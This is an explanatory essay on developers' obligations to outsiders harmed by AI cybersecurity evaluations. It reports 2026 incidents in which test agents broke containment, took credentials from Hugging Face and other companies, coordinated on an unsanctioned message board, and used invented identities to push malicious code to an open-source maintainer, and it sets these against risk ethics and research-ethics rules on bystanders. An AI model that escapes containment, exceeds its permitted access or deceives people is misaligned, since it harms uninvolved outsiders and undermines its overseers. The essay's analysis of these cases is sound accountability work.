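# What AI developers owe outsiders put at risk by internal experiments

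## How internal AI tests came to harm outsiders

Companies that train advanced AI models test and use them in-house before releasing them. Some tests measure how much damage a model could do, and developers often switch off the released product's protections for these tests. In 2026, several such experiments reached outside organisations' computers. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers and companies share AI models and data. Within about two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported incidents of their own.

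The people affected were outsiders who neither took part in the experiment nor dealt with the developer about it. Both ethics and law bear on what a developer owes them before an experiment and after one goes wrong. Regulators have begun to consider this question too. In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the European Union could open formal investigations that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

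### What the tests are, and why developers remove safeguards

A model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT, which takes in text and produces text in response. An agent is a model running inside software that turns its text into actions. It can run commands, open web pages, read the results and continue for hours without anyone approving each step.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, which can differ a good deal from how it usually behaves. A common format in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which testers set up an imaginary company's network, hide a piece of secret text (the flag) on one of its machines, and tell the agent to break in and fetch it. The attack is harmless only because the target is fake and the agent can't reach any real systems.

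Containment is the set of technical and organisational barriers that should keep an experiment's effects inside the laboratory. The main barrier is the sandbox, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as an isolated virtual computer that limits both the code a model can run and its effect on anything outside. OpenAI also cuts off internet access for some tasks. An escape is any event in which an experiment's effects get past containment and reach outsiders. The model may have forced its way through, or somebody may have left a connection open.

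Released models also have filters, which developers call classifiers, and monitoring to block or flag dangerous behaviour. Testers remove these safeguards so that they can measure what the model itself can do. In its first disclosure of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that it estimates "maximal cyber capabilities" this way, and it uses the results to decide which protections the released version needs. AISI, which tests developers' models for the British government, had also been giving its agents open internet access, reasoning that a capable human attacker would have it.

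Testing without safeguards has a real purpose, but Anthropic writes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its models did to outsiders. OpenAI checked afterward and found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that normally surround ChatGPT. Both companies are judging their own products and have an interest in reassuring customers. But if they are even roughly right, outsiders faced a danger that the ordinary products did not pose, because the developers chose to test without these protections for the sake of measurement.

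### Hugging Face and the other services that OpenAI's models reached

The OpenAI test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They included 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. Agents that got stuck looked for solutions elsewhere and inferred that Hugging Face might host some. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale, ran with reduced safeguards and accounted for less of the activity.

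OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, has the most detailed list of what the agents obtained. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, which do live work for its users, and gained full control of at least one production machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, code and internal messaging. They also altered a private code repository, though the change never reached released software. Some of the harm was to Hugging Face's users. One agent downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account, and others copied rows of private data into public datasets.

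Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, and said that the company was still working out whether customer or partner data was among them. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that other people build on, which would have spread the harm much further. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists, reported the break-in to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their own access tokens. The disclosure put no figure on any of this. Fortune (2026) quoted an employee who helped to write the company's later post-mortem as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On the evidence so far, the agent seems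 to have taken data and credentials and used up staff time, but destroyed little or nothing.

Accounts of how long the attack lasted differ, mostly because they measure different things. The blogger skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and puts the time inside the company's infrastructure at roughly two and a half days. OpenAI dates the compromise of production systems to 11–13 July, which fits that estimate, but its agents had reached the internet on 8 July. The outside investigators give the widest window. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In his summary of their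 findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board over 7–13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. That figure is the size of the collective, not the number of agents inside Hugging Face.

Hugging Face was the worst hit, but on 28 July OpenAI reported in an update that the agents had also accessed four accounts on four other services. They used one to relay their traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. The August report describes two of the outsiders in more detail. The agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing firm, and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. They also kept stolen credentials in someone's account at a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised, and OpenAI found no sign of damage to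 Organization 1 beyond the one account. The harm to the account holders was modest but unusual, because the logs of a break-in at Hugging Face would have pointed to them.

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have, and around the same time agents in unrelated research used other people's credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that it could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They took it offline and fixed the problems they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning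 signs. OpenAI says in its defence that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the agents' message board or grasp what it meant, but it accepts with hindsight that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

When OpenAI reviewed its older training and test activity after July, it found another case, which it reported to the Australian government nearly three months after the event. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), one of its models had reached four Australian government systems in June, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The facts of this case are much less settled. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI says that the model saw aggregate health statistics and internal file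 names, while the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, says that it also wrote files to an internal server. Neither side has found evidence that the model accessed patients' records. Martin's *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (2026) reports a review of archived copies of the site which suggests that the portal itself directed visitors to the data without asking them to log in, so the model may not have broken in at all. At the time, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs, so outsiders could not establish what had happened.

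### Anthropic, Meta and a shared testing firm

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations. All six involved test environments from Irregular, a security firm that builds and runs evaluations for several developers. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular.

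Four of the six runs hit the same victim, whose web domain happened to match the name of the fictional target. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic rates as the most serious impact it found. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. It stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application.

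Anthropic's total of three organisations therefore includes only those whose infrastructure a model entered and then exploited. It leaves out the owners of the thousands of machines that the research model probed but did not pursue, and presumably also the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

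Other developers had used the same firm. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular evaluation, again because the site shared its name with a fictional target, and then found and used credentials to operate the site. On 5 August, Meta said that a model had hacked another company after an error by its testing partner (Reuters, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, 2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited people familiar with the matter who named the model as Muse Spark 1.1, one of whom said that it had changed the other company's internal systems. If that source is right, the company suffered more than a loss of confidentiality. Meta's public statements were short, and two days after its disclosure the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to its chief executive,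 questioning the company's containment, its monitoring and its process for authorising tests with reduced safeguards.

These may not all be separate victims. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* states that every disclosure after Anthropic's refers to the same underlying issue, and that models from a few of its customers attacked the same real domain. Most likely, models from two or three of the world's largest AI companies attacked one little-known website, which Irregular says lacked several common security practices. Irregular's account differs somewhat from Anthropic's. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios, only one of which depended on the coincidence of names.

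### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models, with the developers' classifiers off and internet access deliberately left on. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to persuade one of the project's maintainers to approve it. It also sent real people messages and files, some of which contained harmful code.

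The maintainer refused, and AISI has identified no resulting real-world harm. The institute takes little comfort from this, writing that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier. Even a failed attack burdens the person who has to stop it, since a maintainer who spends an afternoon arguing with invented people has done unpaid work for someone else's experiment.

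AISI's ten runs in 122 is about one in twelve. Anthropic's six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and Irregular puts its own incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. These rates are not comparable, partly because AISI counted failed attempts while Anthropic counted successful intrusions. AISI's runs also shared one difficult challenge, which a faulty prompt sometimes made look impossible to solve within the rules, whereas Anthropic's total covers a wide range of tests. The odds seem to depend heavily on how the testers set things up. Even a tiny chance per run can add up, since Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release.

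### Three routes from the laboratory to the outsider

An experiment can reach outsiders because the set-up is faulty, because the model breaks containment, or because the developer has given the test to an outside organisation whose precautions fail. These categories can overlap because the first two describe the cause of an escape and the third describes who was in charge, and most of the 2026 incidents fell under more than one.

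| Incident | Who ran or supplied the test | Was the internet meant to be reachable? | How the effects got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face and related accounts | OpenAI | No | The models broke containment |
| Three organisations entered by Claude models | Anthropic, with environments from Irregular | No | Faulty set-up |
| Website exploited by an OpenAI model | Irregular | No | Faulty set-up |
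| Company hacked by a Meta model | Meta, with Irregular | No | Faulty set-up |
| Open-source maintainers and others | AISI | Yes | The agents went beyond their task over an open connection |

AISI says its incident was not an escape, meaning that no agent broke out of the sandbox. That is technically accurate, but it makes no difference to the people the agents tried to deceive, because the effects still reached them. The Australian case does not fit the table yet because the parties still disagree about what the model did.

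Anthropic argues that its incidents are "otherwise quite different" from OpenAI's. It found them through its own review. Its models got out through access that had been left open, whereas OpenAI's exploited a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's models also acted on a false belief that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour match what its developers intend. It adds that its newest model stopped once it had worked out that the target was real.

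Much of this argument is persuasive. An agent told to attack a simulation and assured that nothing real is connected is in a different position from one that breaks through the barriers around it. The argument is weakest for the four Opus 4.7 runs, which were also the most harmful. By Anthropic's account, the model recognised in all four that the system was real and kept going. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions from the newest model's better conduct, since three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

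The contrast also matters more to the developer than to the victim, because it bears on which precaution was missing. Checking every path to the internet before a test begins is ordinary diligence, and Anthropic lists it among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. Containing a model that can discover unknown flaws is a harder engineering problem, and a developer might take many precautions and still fail. When an outside firm runs the test, there is also the question of who is responsible. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta's spokesperson, who attributed the episode to "a misconfiguration by Irregular".

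### Outsiders, users and the law's starting points

Harm to outsiders is a different problem from harm to the users of a released product, but public tallies tend to mix the two. The Decoder reports METR's count of 44 incidents involving the large developers' agents, which includes faked results and actions that users did not want as well as breakouts from test environments. A user whose coding agent deletes the wrong files chose the product, accepted its terms and can complain to the company that sold it. The operator of the website that shared a name with Irregular's fictional target had not chosen a product or agreed to any terms, and had no seller to complain to. Hugging Face is also an outsider, even though OpenAI was one of its customers, because that relationship had nothing to do with ExploitGym. Irregular is not an outsider, because it took part in the tests.

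An outsider with no contract covering the experiment usually has to seek compensation under the general law of accidents, which has three basic ideas. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a given class of people. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care where such a duty exists. Strict liability makes whoever causes the harm pay for it, however careful they were. Much of a negligence claim by Hugging Face would probably concern the decision to resume testing on 7 July. Under strict liability, the company would not need to show that this was a bad decision.

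## When researchers may put people at risk who are not taking part

Negligence and strict liability determine who pays after an accident, but not whether a developer may run an experiment that could harm people who haven't agreed to it and mostly don't know about it. When philosophers discuss imposing risk on people without their consent, they usually use ordinary examples such as driving and flying. Medical researchers have had to deal with the problem in practice, because a volunteer in a trial can infect someone outside it.

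A rule against putting anyone at risk without their consent would forbid driving, because every car journey exposes strangers to a small chance of death and no driver asks their permission. Using the roads hardly counts as consent, since a child on the pavement hasn't agreed to anything and most adults have no realistic way of avoiding traffic. The rule would also forbid flying over houses and most building work. Few people would accept a morality that strict, so the question is which risks are permissible without consent.

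The philosopher Robert Nozick, who believed in very strong individual rights, saw that risk posed a problem for his own position. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked how small the chance of violating someone's rights must be before imposing that chance stops being a violation. If a right completely forbids a harm, the right alone doesn't easily explain why a one-in-a-million chance of that harm is acceptable but a one-in-a-thousand chance is not.

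### Three accounts of permissible risk

One way out is to weigh the benefits against the risks. The argument goes:

1. The expected harm of an act is each person's chance of harm multiplied by its severity, added up over everyone affected.
2. The expected benefit is the same sum for gains.
3. A gain to one person can make up for a loss to another.
4. An act is therefore permissible without consent if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm and no available alternative does better.

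Driving passes this test easily, at least for journeys that matter to someone. Consent still has a place, because people value control over their own lives. Nir Eyal's essay *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics* bases the right to consent on the value of personal autonomy, which is part of what makes lives go well. Critics mostly attack the third premise. They object that the person who bears the risk may get none of the benefit, and that under it a large enough benefit to other people would justify almost any risk to that person.

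Contractualism, the theory that T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), tries to avoid this by looking at people one at a time:

1. Conduct is permissible if it follows a rule that nobody could reasonably reject.
2. To test a rule, compare the strongest complaint that any single person has against it with the strongest complaint that any single person would have against the alternatives. Small gains to many people do not add up to outweigh a grave burden on one.
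3. A person's complaint about a risk is the harm, discounted by the chance that it will happen to that person.
4. A risk is therefore permissible if a rule allowing it leaves nobody with a stronger complaint than somebody would have under every alternative.

On this account, driving is acceptable because a ban would heavily burden nearly everyone, while a rule of careful driving exposes each person to only a small risk. The argument depends mainly on the discounting in the third premise, which contractualists disagree about. Johann Frick defends it in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). But in a country with millions of drivers somebody will certainly die, and that person's complaint is about death, not a small chance of death. Contractualism has trouble permitting driving without discounting, but a company could use discounting to justify quite serious harm to a few people as long as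 it couldn't tell in advance who they would be.

John Oberdiek also takes a contractualist view in *Imposing Risk* (2017). He argues that the problem with a risk that never turns into harm is that it takes away safe options. Someone who happens to miss a hidden trap on the walk home has still lost the chance to walk home safely. For Oberdiek, how risky an act is depends on the available evidence, not the outcome, so a lucky result doesn't excuse a reckless act.

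The remaining account starts from fairness between the person who creates a risk and the person who bears it:

1. People who expose each other to similar risks, and who share the benefits of doing so, have no complaint against each other.
2. Someone who exposes others to a much greater or different risk gains at their expense.
3. Compensation can correct this.
4. Imposing a risk is therefore permissible if the risk is mutual or if the person who imposes it compensates the others.

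The legal scholar George Fletcher developed the idea of reciprocal risk in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). Two pilots flying in the same area endanger each other about equally, but a pilot whose plane falls on a house has put the people inside in a danger they never posed to the pilot. Ordinary careful drivers are like the two pilots, and a reckless driver is like the one who hits the house. Fletcher was explaining who should recover damages, and he did not conclude that flying should be banned. His argument therefore supports allowing a risky activity and making those responsible pay for the harm more directly than it supports a ban.

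Nozick gave several reasons why compensating people for harm is not always enough. If people know that strangers are allowed to break their arms as long as they pay afterwards, they will live in fear, even if nobody ever touches them. No payment can compensate a dead person. And some people who put others at risk could never afford the damages. These limits matter for AI experiments, where a developer can probably afford to replace a small company's servers but can't make stolen data private again.

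The philosopher of risk Sven Ove Hansson combines parts of these views in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He argues that everyone begins with a right not to be exposed to risk by others. This right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving can therefore be permitted, since even people who never drive benefit from ambulances and deliveries. But an overall gain to society isn't enough. Pedestrians bear more of the danger than drivers do, so an equitable system has to give them something in return, such as speed limits, pavements and compulsory insurance. This seems the most useful of the tests for a new technology, because applying it means examining the arrangements around the risky act as well as the size of the risk.

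### Whom the American research rules protect

Research ethics has the most developed rules about risking harm to people for the sake of knowledge, but they were designed for people who take part. The main American rules, known as the Common Rule, are in part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They apply to research on human subjects that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates (HHS, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). An institutional review board, a committee usually based at a university or hospital, must approve most such research before it starts.

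*Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher either obtains information through intervention or interaction and then uses or analyses it, or obtains or generates identifiable private information. Both conditions require that somebody is studying the person, so being in danger from the research is not enough. If a man in a vaccine trial infects his wife, she is not a subject unless the researchers also collect data about her.

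Most outsiders harmed by AI tests would fall well outside this definition. Hugging Face is a company, not a living individual, and OpenAI was studying its own models. The closest case is probably the British AI Security Institute's test, in which agents wrote to the maintainer of an open-source project under invented names. But the rules define interaction as contact between investigator and subject, and the institute had not set out to learn anything about the maintainer. The Common Rule also wouldn't apply to a British institute's own tests or an American company's privately funded ones unless a federal agency supported or regulated them.

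Paragraph (a)(2) of section 46.111 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, narrows the boards' task further. A board must find that risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits to subjects and the importance of the expected knowledge. It should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. If a study of how computer viruses spread helped criminals write better ones, this rule would exclude that harm from the board's assessment.

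The paragraph is less clear about bystanders, the usual word in research ethics for people at risk who are not taking part. Hausman (2007), in *Third-Party Risks in Research*, distinguishes the risks of carrying out a study from the risks of its findings. On his reading, boards should weigh only the risks to subjects from carrying it out. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary on research, takes a broader view in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). It notes that nothing in the rules forbids boards to consider bystanders. Boards must also have procedures for reporting unexpected problems involving risks "to subjects or others", and must consider the fetus when a pregnant woman takes part. Hausman is probably closer to what the drafters intended, since the approval criteria mention only subjects, but SACHRP is right that a board may do more than the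 minimum.

### The dispute over who should protect bystanders

Research can hurt bystanders. In 1975 the US government began to compensate the families of men whom researchers had left untreated in the Tuskegee syphilis study. According to SACHRP, the payments covered 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught the disease as a result. Jonathan Kimmelman's *Medical Research, Risk, and Bystanders* (2005) documented many less notorious examples and started an argument about who was responsible for preventing such harm. Kimmelman later described the standard approach as a "refereed transaction model", in which researcher and volunteer make a deal and a board acts as referee. A board in that role has little reason to consider people outside the deal.

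David Resnik and Richard Sharp argued in 2006 that review boards should protect bystanders because researchers, like everyone else, have a duty to avoid causing harm. They proposed limiting the duty to people whom the research affects directly. Two years later, *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* summarised the dispute and reported a similar limit, under which researchers and boards should deal with bystander risks they can identify and prevent.

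Hausman accepted that bystanders need protection but thought that review boards were the wrong bodies to provide it. He gave four reasons:

- Protecting bystanders requires public policy, and boards have no way to coordinate their decisions or set general rules.
- Research on plants, animals or nanotechnology can endanger people just as research on human subjects can, but boards never see it.
- The interests of bystanders can conflict with those of subjects, whom boards exist to protect.
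- Bystanders can't usually consent, so they need stricter protection than subjects do, and a board handling both would tend to apply one standard to both.

Hausman's main example was a proposal to keep a dying patient alive with a monkey's liver until a human one became available. The patient had little to lose, but the transplant might have introduced a new disease into the human population. The board at the University of Wisconsin limited its review to the patient's interests, but only after hearing that other people had been alerted to the wider danger. Hausman wanted representative institutions to decide such cases, because he thought people put at risk by research should have some say in how it is regulated.

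His second reason applies closely to AI. A cybersecurity evaluation with no human subjects can harm more people than a drug trial with hundreds, so it makes little sense to review the danger only when a study has subjects. The other side could answer that an imperfect reviewer is better than none, which was roughly SACHRP's conclusion in 2022. It recommended that boards identify bystander risks greater than the ordinary risks of daily life and try to minimise them, considering how probable, serious, foreseeable and direct the harm is. The board can rely on a specialist body, such as a radiation safety committee, where one already covers the danger. SACHRP's recommendations are advisory and did not change the Common Rule.

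The positions had hardly changed by 2021, when the federal Office for Human Research Protections held a workshop on the question (OHRP, 2021). The programme included Kimmelman on why bystander protections make good policy, Resnik on a framework for review boards, and Hausman, who was still asking whether boards were the right bodies.

*Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) partly answers Hausman by proposing that the agencies that fund research take the lead. According to the University of Washington's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*, the agencies would build a national database of ethicists, scientists, clinicians, policy experts and patient representatives. They would also check incoming proposals for two warning signs, which are a substantial risk to bystanders who can't protect themselves, and a contentious risk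 combined with a benefit to society that depends heavily on circumstances. A small group drawn from the database would examine any proposal that had both. This seems a sensible design for publicly funded medicine, but it relies on the funder's ability to withhold money. An AI developer that pays for its own tests has no such funder, so somebody else would have to require the review.

### The Zika trial

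In 2016 two US government bodies, the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, received a proposal for a human challenge trial of a Zika vaccine. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers under controlled conditions, which can show much faster than an ordinary trial whether a vaccine works. Zika is usually mild in adults but can cause severe brain damage in a fetus. The two bodies set up an independent panel to review the ethics. In *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2017), the panel concluded that such a trial could be ethical in principle but that nobody should run one yet.

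The best estimates put volunteers' risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause lasting disability, at 1.1 to 2.3 per 10,000 infections. The panel judged the known risks to volunteers to be roughly in line with those of early drug trials in healthy people, but stressed that much was still uncertain. It worried more about sexual partners and pregnancies. Among infected pregnant women in a US registry, 6% of pregnancies led to birth defects, rising to 11% when exposure came in the first three months. A Brazilian study found abnormalities in 42% of cases overall and 55% after infection in the first three months.

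Researchers running malaria and dengue trials can protect outsiders by keeping volunteers in isolation until they test negative. Zika made that difficult because nobody knew how long a volunteer could infect others. One woman had caught it from her partner between 34 and 41 days after his infection, and other researchers had found the virus in semen after as long as 93 days. Most challenge trials confine people for no more than ten days. Longer confinement would have reduced the risk to partners, but it would also have made the trial harder to run by burdening volunteers and putting many people off taking part.

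The panel held that risks to bystanders are reasonable only if researchers can reduce them to "near-zero". Its main reason was that bystanders generally can't know about the risk, protect themselves from it or consent to it. It added that some bystanders are children, and that people react especially badly to risks others impose on them, which could damage public trust in vaccine research. This standard is stricter than weighing benefits against risks, but it is somewhat vague, since the panel gave no number for near-zero and used malaria and dengue trials as its benchmark.

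One of the panel's suggestions, which it admitted was counterintuitive, was to enrol only women. A male volunteer could infect a partner who knew nothing of the trial and was pregnant or became pregnant later. If the volunteer is a woman, researchers can counsel her, test her for pregnancy and obtain her consent, so more of the risk falls on someone who has agreed to it. Women also seemed less likely than men to infect their partners. The panel did not think this would remove the problem, because any such plan relies on volunteers being honest about their sex lives and careful with contraception.

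The panel also held that the trial was worth doing only if it was the best way to answer an important question. It considered three possible purposes. Learning how the virus behaves was a weak one, because animal research and case studies could supply much of the same information. Speeding up a vaccine was a better one, but the panel found no sign that the government, the drug companies or the regulator would wait for the results before deciding what to do next. The strongest was to keep vaccine research going if the epidemic faded and left too few natural infections to study, but that had not happened by early 2017.

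The scientists planning the trial thought the panel had exaggerated the danger. According to the New York Times' *Ethicists Call for More Scrutiny of 'Human-Challenge' Trials* (2018), they called its concerns hypothetical and said it had not considered their proposed protocol. One of them, Anna Durbin, pointed out in an interview with IRB Advisor, *Researcher*, that more than 40,000 travel-related cases had led to only about 40 known sexual transmissions, or about one in 1,000. At that rate, a trial that infected 50 volunteers and took no precautions would have about a 5% chance of infecting even one partner, and the worst harm would follow only if that partner were pregnant.

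Durbin's figure deserves weight, but it is probably too low. Most Zika infections cause few or no symptoms, so doctors would have missed many infected partners. She also acknowledged having little good data on how long patients shed live virus, because the usual test detects fragments that may not be infectious. The panel wanted this evidence before a trial began. That seems right when the possible harm is lifelong brain damage in a child, although a panel that required complete certainty would never approve a trial.

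The plan the researchers described in 2018 used minimal doses, a quarantined hospital unit and women as the first volunteers, close to the precautions the panel had discussed. Members of the panel, writing for The Hastings Center, explained that their judgement reflected the situation in February 2017, which had since changed as vaccine trials in the field grew harder. Durbin's group eventually went ahead with women who were not pregnant, and presented its first results in 2023. The objection about risk to bystanders therefore delayed the research and changed its design, but did not end it.

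### When the person at risk can be told

HIV trials pose a similar danger to sexual partners, but researchers have more ways to deal with it. Drugs can suppress HIV so well that a patient effectively can't pass it on through sex. Researchers sometimes ask participants to stop taking those drugs for a while to find out whether an experimental treatment can control the virus by itself. If it fails, the virus returns and the participant may become infectious. Jean-Daniel Lelièvre and Laurent Hocqueloux reported in 2019 that a participant in a French trial had infected a sexual partner in this way.

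Researchers can identify a participant's regular partner. They can ask the participant to bring the partner in, explain what is happening, and offer tests and preventive drugs. The partner can then agree to the risk or avoid it. This works less well for casual partners. It can also require participants to reveal that they have HIV, an example of the conflict between subjects and bystanders that Hausman described. Participants may also take more risks because they overestimate how well an experimental treatment protects them. SACHRP suggests that boards check whether the counselling deals with this.

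Consent and containment can to some extent replace each other. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes a view that researchers should seek consent from people whom volunteers might infect, and notes that strict isolation can remove the need for this by bringing the risk close to zero. A volunteer's partner who understands and accepts the danger may reasonably face a higher risk, but people whom the researchers can't find or inform have only containment to protect them.

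### An experiment that could reach anyone with a networked computer

An AI test seems much more like the Zika trial than the HIV trial, because a cyber agent that reaches the internet could attack almost any connected machine, and no developer could ask billions of people for consent. But some of the outsiders at risk in 2026 were easier to identify. Irregular could have checked whether its fictional target's web address belonged to a real organisation. After the misuse of credentials on Hugging Face in late May, OpenAI could have warned the company, which could then have taken its own precautions.

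For the many outsiders whom nobody could have identified in advance, weighing benefits against risks permits more than most people would expect. The known damage from the 2026 tests was fairly modest, and it could be very valuable to learn that a model can break into well-defended systems before criminals have access to it, so the benefits might well outweigh the risks, even counting the escapes. But the tests must also be compared with the alternatives, most obviously the same tests with better containment. Checking that a test machine has no path to the internet costs very little compared with training a model, so the benefits don't justify Anthropic's escapes, even if they justify the evaluations themselves. The answer is less clear when a model gets out by finding an unknown flaw, because stronger barriers against that are expensive and may not work.

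The result also depends on whether the assessment covers one run or the whole programme. Anthropic found unauthorised access in about one of every 23,500 runs. If every run carried that chance independently, 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of at least one intrusion. Real runs aren't independent, so this figure is only an illustration. But a developer that judged each run separately could call every one safe and still expect to break into somebody's computer before long, so the near-zero standard makes sense only for the programme as a whole.

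This case is difficult for contractualists who discount complaints by probability. Hundreds of millions of people and organisations have connected machines, and in 2026 the tests broke into the systems of only a handful. Each outsider's chance of harm was tiny, so each one's complaint beforehand was weak, and it would still be weak if there were ten times as many victims. Even so, a reasonable person has grounds to reject a rule that lets developers use whatever containment they find convenient, because a stricter rule would take some time and money but still allow the tests. A complete ban is easier to reject, because outsiders would then face released models whose dangers nobody had measured. Timing also matters, given Oberdiek's emphasis on evidence. OpenAI already had warnings by 7 July, so resuming its cyber evaluations that day was riskier on the available evidence than it would have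 been in early spring.

Fletcher's test gives the clearest result. The developer should pay for the harm, even if it was entitled to run the experiment, because the risk was not reciprocal. Hugging Face did not run experiments that might break into OpenAI, and neither did the owner of the little-known website that shared its name with a fictional target. A badly secured website can endanger other people, because criminals can use it to launch attacks, but that danger is smaller and of a different kind. The developer has to find the victims to pay them, though, and some of those in 2026 had noticed nothing. Developers may also lack the insurance or money to pay.

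The Zika panel's near-zero standard can fairly be called too strict for these experiments. The panel was concerned with brain damage in babies, while most victims of the 2026 tests had to replace passwords and rebuild servers. Criminals also probe internet-connected machines constantly, so an agent that scans a website and moves on may add little to the risk the site already faces. This is a good reason to treat scans differently from break-ins, but a weaker reason to tolerate break-ins, since the frequency of crime doesn't entitle researchers to break into strangers' machines. The harm could also quickly become more severe, because an agent looking for useful credentials may not recognise that the machine it has taken over belongs to a hospital, or may carry on even if it does. Escapes from biological laboratories raise the same problem of rare accidents with a very wide range of possible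 harm.

Under Hansson's test, the present arrangements are hard to defend. Outsiders may benefit from capability evaluations, but the developer chooses the tests, sets the level of containment and gains most from the resulting product. The people at risk have no say and no assurance of compensation. Tests could become part of an equitable system if developers had to meet containment standards, notify victims promptly and pay for the damage.

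### Safety tests and commercial tests

Developers could argue that their case is better than this, because many such tests are meant to protect the public. This argument has some merit. Much of the value of a safety test is an external benefit, one that goes to society and not to the company that pays for the test. If a test shows that a model can attack hospitals and the developer then blocks this ability, even people who never use the model are safer. A test that only makes a coding product faster mainly benefits the developer and its customers. Outsiders have more reason to accept a small risk for a safety test, whether because the total benefit is larger or because they share in it.

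But the two purposes often can't be separated. OpenAI uses its cyber evaluations to decide which protections a released model needs, so the same test protects the public and moves a product toward sale. The developer also creates the danger that the test measures. A chemical company that tests whether its new solvent explodes is doing something useful, but it can't treat protecting the neighbours from that solvent as a favour that offsets the test's risk to them. The argument that protecting the public justifies the risk is stronger when the danger would exist anyway, for example because criminals already have an equally capable model from another source.

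The Zika panel's questions about social value are a better guide than the developer's stated motive. The panel asked whether anyone would act on the results. A safety test has little social value if the developer has already fixed the release date and would ship the model whatever the test showed. The panel also asked whether a less dangerous method could provide the same knowledge. It allowed greater social value to justify greater risk to volunteers, who could consent, but it still wanted the risk to bystanders close to zero.

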